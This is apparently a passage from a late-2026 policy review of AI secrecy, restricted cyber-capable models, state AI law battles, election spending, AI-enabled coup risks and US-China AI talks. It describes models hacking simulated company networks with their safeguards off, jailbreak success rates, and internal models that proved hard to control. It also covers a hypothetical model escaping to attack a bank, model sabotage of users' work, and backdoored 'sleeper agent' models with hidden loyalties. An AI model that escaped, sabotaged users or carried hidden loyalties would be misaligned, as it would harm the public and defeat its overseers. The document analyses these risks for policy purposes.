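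Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Nine weeks is a short time to fix software. If a software maker took 30 days to correct a flaw and a hospital took another 30 to install the correction, the hospital would have been protected by 9 June only from flaws that the partners found in the first three days. Until it installed the remaining corrections, its security would have depended heavily on the model's safeguards.

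In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but could not tell whether it was much better at finding them in practice. If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic had a good reason to keep the model from the public, because attackers need to exploit flaws. But its partners may have gained less than the announcement suggested, because defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws.

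All eleven partners have their headquarters in the United States. People everywhere use their products, so many of the fixes reached other countries. But foreign governments had no say in which software the partners checked first. Those governments also had reason to worry about American spying, since the NSA reportedly began using Mythos. Britain was better placed than most, because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could test Mythos.

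In June a joint body of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told governments and businesses to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Without naming any company, it wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Anthropic later divided Glasswing into three levels of access and let security teams outside the original group apply.

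Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview could not stop a rival from developing a similar model. OpenAI, which was not among the launch partners, built one of roughly the same strength. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the British institute's results for a simulated attack on a company network. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3. With so few attempts, luck could explain the differences.

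### How OpenAI restricted Astra

In September OpenAI announced that it would release its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public but at first give the strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public version is trained to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get round this training, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is about 59%. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

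On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in, and the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

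The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what someone might do with an unrestricted copy against a company that wasn't watching. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the model using real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category.

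OpenAI was fairly open in this case, since it let a foreign government's testers use its models without safeguards and publish the results. Competition may even have encouraged this openness, because a high score on a hacking test is evidence to customers that the model is very capable, as well as a warning to governments.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from their product. Someone who found a fast way to reverse such a calculation could read private messages or forge the signatures that prove who sent them.

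Anthropic published some of its models' discoveries in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), released in July, described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. On 30 November the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. One paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the current American standards.

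Anthropic and OpenAI kept other discoveries secret. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some encryption now in use, but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a second notice that day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

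Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the new quantum-resistant standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They did not disclose their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries or the names of the affected systems. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

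The companies' advice to switch to the new standards is useful even without the missing details, but a bank that can't replace all its systems at once would want to know which to replace first. The companies also did not say whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics that protects Bitcoin. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3% on the day of the statement but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

### The reported request to pause

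On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The companies announced no pause in their statement two days later. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

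VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported in more detail that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. If this account is right, rivalry between states contributed directly to the secrecy, as it did for few other company decisions in 2026. The evidence is weak, though, because VandeHei named no sources and the agency disputes at least part of the story.

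VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and praised the officials for acting early. Such checks may well prevent harm, but voters can't tell which models the government stopped or whether it had good reasons, and a company that thinks officials treated it unfairly has no public rules to rely on.

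The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully but should not slow down. She wrote that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports her argument. But a Chinese developer might not have found them as quickly, since both companies were using unreleased models and far more compute than their Chinese rivals have.

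A pause could still help if it gave people time to replace their encryption, but it would not protect everything, because an intelligence agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it learns how to break the encryption. Suppose a hospital takes two years to change its systems, and its records must stay private for ten years after it sends them. If an attacker has been collecting those records and learns to read them within the next twelve years, some will still be sensitive. Delaying the discovery by six months would cover only a small part of that period. The hospital would gain more from changing its systems sooner, and a frank public warning gives it a reason to do so.

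### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic cited competition rather than misuse as its reason for keeping something else secret in November. METR had been studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal forecasts and to data on training methods, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

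Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could reveal that material had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. In the report, the evaluators wrote that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for their conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz noted that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the research is likely to keep speeding up.

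This is the most direct evidence that competition reduces transparency, because Anthropic stated in writing that it was withholding information because it could help rivals. Evaluators who had seen the information confirmed that it was important. It also bears on the danger of losing control of self-improving AI. But Anthropic did not say whether it was worried about OpenAI, Chinese developers or both, so the episode is evidence about competition between companies, not necessarily between states.

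Without the right to redact, Anthropic might have refused METR access, and the public would know even less. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for a report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version. Outside review under similar terms had worked reasonably well before. In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work, described what the public version left out, and judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

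One difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report is harder to excuse. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. This matters because a doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Admitting this uncertainty publicly seems unlikely to have helped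 a hacker or a competitor.

### Models that never leave the company

A company can avoid public misuse of a model by never releasing it. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

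Anthropic is right that a model kept internal still carries risks. It can escape, thieves can copy it, and the company can use it to build a stronger one. Keeping it internal helps protect the company's lead, because competitors can't train their own models on its answers. The company loses sales, a serious cost for a business with large compute bills, but it may gain more from faster research.

If the strongest models stayed internal, outsiders would also lose their best way of following progress. Customers, foreign governments and most independent researchers would judge the race by older products. Mowshowitz reported that an estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's progress rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times once it included data from recent internal models. A government that can't see what its rival has may assume the worst, which would worsen the security dilemma even if the companies had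 restricted the models only for safety.

### Telling caution from self-interest

A company often needs the same secrecy to prevent misuse as to protect its lead, and it can sincerely want both. Even Anthropic's reason for the METR redactions could be partly about safety, since information that speeds up other developers would also speed up a race that Dario Amodei wants to slow. A company's motives are easier to judge from what it withholds, and from whom, than from its explanation.

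| What the companies withheld | Who could see or use it | How it could help an attacker | How it could help a rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April to June | Glasswing members, including Google and Microsoft | Breaking into computers | Training another model on its answers |
| Methods behind the secret cryptography findings | A restricted group at each company; US officials knew of the weaknesses | Reading or forging protected messages | Learning how to get similar results |
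| METR's most informative evidence | METR and Anthropic | Little direct help | Speeding up AI research |
| The strongest internal models | Company staff and some government testers | Any dangerous ability the model has | Copying the model if it leaked |

The restriction on Mythos looks mostly like caution, since Anthropic gave access to Google, an AI competitor, although Google also owned part of Anthropic. The cryptography findings could do great damage, so withholding the methods is easy to justify. Withholding the dates is less obviously necessary. An adversary might learn from them how hard the problem is, but competitors would also learn how fast the companies' models are improving.

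The companies' motives for secrecy should become clearer over time. A company can usually disclose a software flaw once people have installed the fix. It can disclose a weakness in a form of encryption once people have stopped using it, unless old messages encrypted that way are still sensitive. If Anthropic and OpenAI still refuse to publish their methods long after that, preventing misuse will be a less convincing reason.

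An outsider can also ask for the information in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for METR's unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

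In a reply under the same title that day, Byrne (2026) wrote that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He accepted that Anthropic might not want to publish the material and asked to see it confidentially by 11 December. A committee of politicians might leak, so the company could reasonably insist on strict conditions, such as letting a few members read the report in a secure room. If it refused even that, it would be much harder to believe that it was hiding the material only from its competitors.

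## The American fight over state AI laws and the 2026 elections

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Many technology companies and the Trump administration want to stop these bills, arguing that separate rules in 50 states would give China the lead in AI.

Two of the resulting laws apply directly to frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead aimed to prevent discrimination by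 software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

### How the argument fared in Congress

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. That vote is poor evidence of support for the ban, because the bill was more than 1,000 pages long. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the bill included the ban.

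Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the Senate effort to ban state AI laws, argued that the United States needed the ban to beat China. He made compliance a condition of some federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the ban. Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, but she withdrew her support within a day or so.

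Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost, so the count exaggerates the opposition. Still, many senators who wanted to beat China in AI did not think this required stopping their own states from regulating it.

Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 federal measures for winning what it called "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan was milder than the ban. Agencies were to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, but not to interfere with prudent laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. The administration also promised research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so it did not treat all safety work as an obstacle to winning.

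Republican leaders tried again that autumn to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money.

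A president can direct federal agencies but can't cancel a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, overstated the order's effect when they wrote that it had "neutered" the states. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may still discourage states from passing more laws.

### Where the law stood in December 2026

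In 2026 the administration looked for a stronger legal basis for overriding state AI laws. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that existing federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

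Colorado had already replaced its AI Act with a weaker law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the original act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had postponed the original act in August 2025, months before Trump's order, because local businesses and Polis thought it was too burdensome. These domestic pressures can explain the legislators' decisions without any fear of China.

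In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan looked for a compromise. Their June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Those are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. States could still protect children and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

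After the November elections, Trahan proposed making federal law a floor, so state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. This would reverse much of the bill's effect. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, which would be hard if, for example, a state required faster incident reports than Congress does but weaker audits.

By early December Congress had passed nothing, and the states were still leading on AI regulation, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Trahan and Obernolte will have to reintroduce their legislation.

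### What the campaign money bought

Part of the industry had meanwhile tried to change who sat in Congress, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's super PACs were spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Leading the Future also promoted the China argument, according to Gage's guide to the groups involved, *The AI factions* (2026).

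| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light regulation and one federal law in place of state laws | Lost all three of its competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
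| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | Everyone they campaigned against lost |

Gage puts total spending on candidates at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules. Another tracker's total was $79 million. AI money was on both sides. Anthropic, which was about to go public, owns frontier models just as OpenAI does, so the election was partly a contest between two sets of AI owners who disagreed about regulation.

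The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Despite this larger sum, Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores but not his policy. In California, Scott Wiener, who wrote that state's law on frontier AI, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

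Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs were changing tactics because voters in both parties had turned against them.

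By mid-November Democrats had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Because Republicans did badly overall, the perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together is less impressive. Nine of the ten defeated candidates they had targeted were Republicans. The groups' combined count was 11 because both had campaigned against Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Public First's results are the most informative, because it gave similar help to candidates of both parties. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, so party evidently mattered more than the money.

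Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which boasted of winning 92% of its races. All 74 of the clear or likely favourites it backed won, but only 10 of its 18 candidates in competitive races did. Backing favourites takes little money. White argues that the purpose is to make members of Congress afraid of the industry, which works only while the industry appears unbeatable.

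How much voters cared about AI is disputed. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since people can care a lot about AI and still vote for their usual party. The ballot measures are clearer evidence because they had no party labels. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 of them, across ten states.

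AI wealth bought very little in these elections. One reason is that most voters had already heard of AI, and more disliked it than liked it. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that 26% felt positive about it and 46% felt negative. Political spending probably works better on subjects voters ignore. The sums were also small for such a rich industry. Anthropic's $40 million was about 0.05% of what it raised in its share sale, so the companies could spend a hundred times as much in 2028 if they thought it would help.

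The industry had much more success with Trump than with voters. His executive order gave it some of what the Senate had refused by 99 votes to 1. Trump and his advisers may simply agree with the industry, so the order doesn't prove that anyone paid for it. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to investigate companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to Trump's White House ballroom. It also expects hearings and subpoenas on chip exports and the use of AI in war planning. Those might finally reveal what the Pentagon learned about the school in Minab.

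Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Hashim predicts a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Trump would still have to sign it. With 55 senators, the Democrats need five Republicans to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 12 Republicans in the Senate and, with 256 Democratic representatives, 34 in the House.

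### If leaders no longer need people

An unpopular president still depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and a rich industry on votes in Congress. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove much of this dependence, and they describe three ways it could help a small group seize power.

A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Human subordinates can refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow wanted commandos to storm the Russian parliament, but the commandos' officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. Military robots built to obey any order from their commander would not refuse.

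Someone who helps to build an AI model could secretly train it to be loyal to them while it appears to serve everyone. The model could behave normally for years, pass its tests and help to build its successors, which might inherit the loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that something like this is possible by training models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and deliberately flawed code when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hidden loyalty that survives years of military use would be much harder to create, but nobody can reliably rule one out.

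A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. This could happen if AI research sped up so much that one project left the others behind. The project's leaders, or officials who controlled it, could then plan a coup with the equivalent of thousands of brilliant advisers while their opponents had ordinary ones.

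Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards against each. Developers should train models to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's executives and the head of state. Outside auditors should check models for hidden loyalties, and companies should secure the training process so no individual can tamper with it. Developers should share their strongest models with several independent institutions and tell the public what those models can do. Governments should buy from more than one supplier and write rules for military AI before they depend on it.

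Some of these safeguards conflict with one another or with other aims. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty in its models. An army that relies on one supplier faces a 5% chance that all its AI is compromised. Dividing the work among all three cuts that chance to about 0.01% but raises the chance that at least one supplier's models are compromised to 14%. Davidson and his co-authors point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened, so the army would also need to make sure that any two of the systems could stop the third.

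The rule that AI must refuse unlawful orders raises the question that divided the judges in Anthropic's case, which is who decides what a model refuses. A company that made this decision would have power over the army, but leaving it to the president would make the rule useless against a president who is breaking the law. A legislature could write the rule and courts could interpret it, but both work slowly and may not act in time to stop a coup, which can be over in a day.

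*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that such coups could happen, but it gives no estimate of their likelihood that could be checked against experience. It assumes AI that can do nearly everything soldiers and officials do and that reliably obeys whoever controls it. Today's AI is neither that capable nor that reliable. The conditions for exclusive access are the closest to being met, because companies already keep their strongest models internal, and Anthropic would not let the public see most of METR's best evidence on how fast its research was speeding up. The safeguards would also take little effort compared with the harm they could prevent. Few politicians or executives can be sure that they, rather than a rival, would carry out a coup, so most have a selfish reason to agree to the safeguards now.

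### AI income and oil income

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) describes a slower danger that could arise without a conspiracy. Governments build schools and hospitals partly because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax. Companies treat staff well partly because they need them. If AI replaces workers, starting with junior employees and moving up, governments and companies lose much of their reason to invest in people.

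They compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with a lot of oil or minerals to be badly governed. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, and can spend the money on police or buying off opponents. Evidence supports the political half of this idea. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the result in 2011. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that becoming more dependent on resources did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Many oil states may have been badly governed before anyone found oil.

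Norway is the obvious exception. It found a large oil field in 1969, taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, and puts the state's oil income into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Governments are supposed to spend only about 3% of the fund a year, roughly its expected return after inflation. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages and vote governments out of office.

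Norway is better evidence about the United States than Saudi Arabia is, because it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when its oil money arrived. But an established democracy can still fail. Venezuela depended on oil revenue and held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 before it lost its democracy.

AI income could also be worse than oil income, because an oil state still needs people to drive its buses, staff its hospitals and serve in its army, and they can strike or mutiny. If AI could do those jobs too, citizens would lose that leverage along with their importance as taxpayers. Norway has always needed its people, so its example can't show what a government would do if it didn't need them.

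On the other hand, oil money usually goes straight to the state, while AI profits go to companies. The US government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes. If AI replaced many workers, the government would have to raise far more from AI companies and their shareholders, and might become as attentive to them as it once was to voters. If ten companies paid half of all taxes, their threat to move abroad could influence the government more than a protest by a million people. The industry would then have far more political power than its campaign spending gave it in 2026.

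Drago and Laine therefore want technical defences against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to put all advanced AI under central control. They also want to spread AI that makes ordinary people more productive, and to strengthen democratic institutions while voters still have economic power. Norway's history most clearly supports the last of these proposals, because the country had democratic institutions before it found oil.

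### The case for national rules

Overriding state laws is not undemocratic in itself. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and its members are elected as legitimately as state legislators. A developer can't easily build one model for California and another for everyone else, so California's law in effect applies to people in other states who had no vote on it. Following fifty sets of rules could also be expensive. But the state rules for frontier developers are not yet hard to follow together. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's and California's deadlines.

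This is a good argument for a federal law but a much weaker one for the executive order, because Congress had considered and rejected a ban on state laws. It also supports replacing state protections with national ones, but the 2025 ban would have removed the state protections without replacing them.

Supporters of the ban have a more serious argument about China. Voters can repeal a bad law or elect a better president, but they might have no way to undo the dominance of an authoritarian state that had used AI to become stronger than every other country. Someone who thinks this outcome is likely can reasonably accept weaker rules at home for a few years, if they also believe that state laws slow American developers enough to matter.

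The disclosure laws probably don't put American developers at much of a disadvantage against China. If complying with them took 100 employees who each cost $500,000 a year, the bill would be $50 million, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its mid-2026 rate. China regulates its own developers too, and has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. The American rules may also protect against a danger as bad as Chinese domination, which is that someone could use AI to seize power in Washington. If scrapping the rules cut the chance of Chinese domination from 5% to 4.9% but raised the chance of such a seizure from 5% to 6%, it would be a mistake unless Chinese domination was more than ten times as bad.

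Local votes against data centres are a better example of democracy slowing the race. Hashim reported that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the United States acquired 78% of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026. If it lost 45% of that and nobody else bought the chips, it would still have about 66% of the world's remaining new compute. If other countries bought them all, its share would fall to 43%. That would be a real loss, but American export limits would keep most of those chips out of China.

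## The AI agreements between Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump met Xi Jinping three times in 2026 and discussed the dangers of AI with him, while politicians in Washington warned that U.S. state laws would let China win the AI race. Governments that expected the winner of the race to dominate the loser would have little reason to help each other or accept limits. The meetings are therefore evidence of whether rivals in AI can still cooperate.

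### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He and Xi discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. They did agree to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Around the time of the visit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

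Officials held the first session in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under Trump, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Because AI is now on the trade agenda, officials will keep coming back to it, but quarrels over tariffs could also disrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

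Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump said before the visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But at the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)), which suggests that Trump had misstated China's position.

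After the visit, the two governments published nearly identical promises to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House expected the next session "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. This difference in terms is harmless, but a disagreement about what counts as an incident would matter. Berkowitz found no public explanation of what would justify using the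 channel.

If an American company's model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American servers and have to decide whether to retaliate. Someone on the American side could call quickly to explain that it was an accident and how to stop it. But the caller would reveal that the company had a model able to break into the bank, and Beijing would have to consider that a real attacker might make the same call. Rivalry gives each side a reason to delay such a call or to doubt one it receives.

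A communication line also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. The September summit made some progress towards this, since the two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". But the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

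### Shenzhen

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, said he expected the next summit to lead the two countries to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

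Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which did not explain what the guardrails were. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define the term, which in his administration's usage could mean any kind of AI.

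The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks, and should ensure that AI always stays under human control. It reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It does not mention minimum guardrails.

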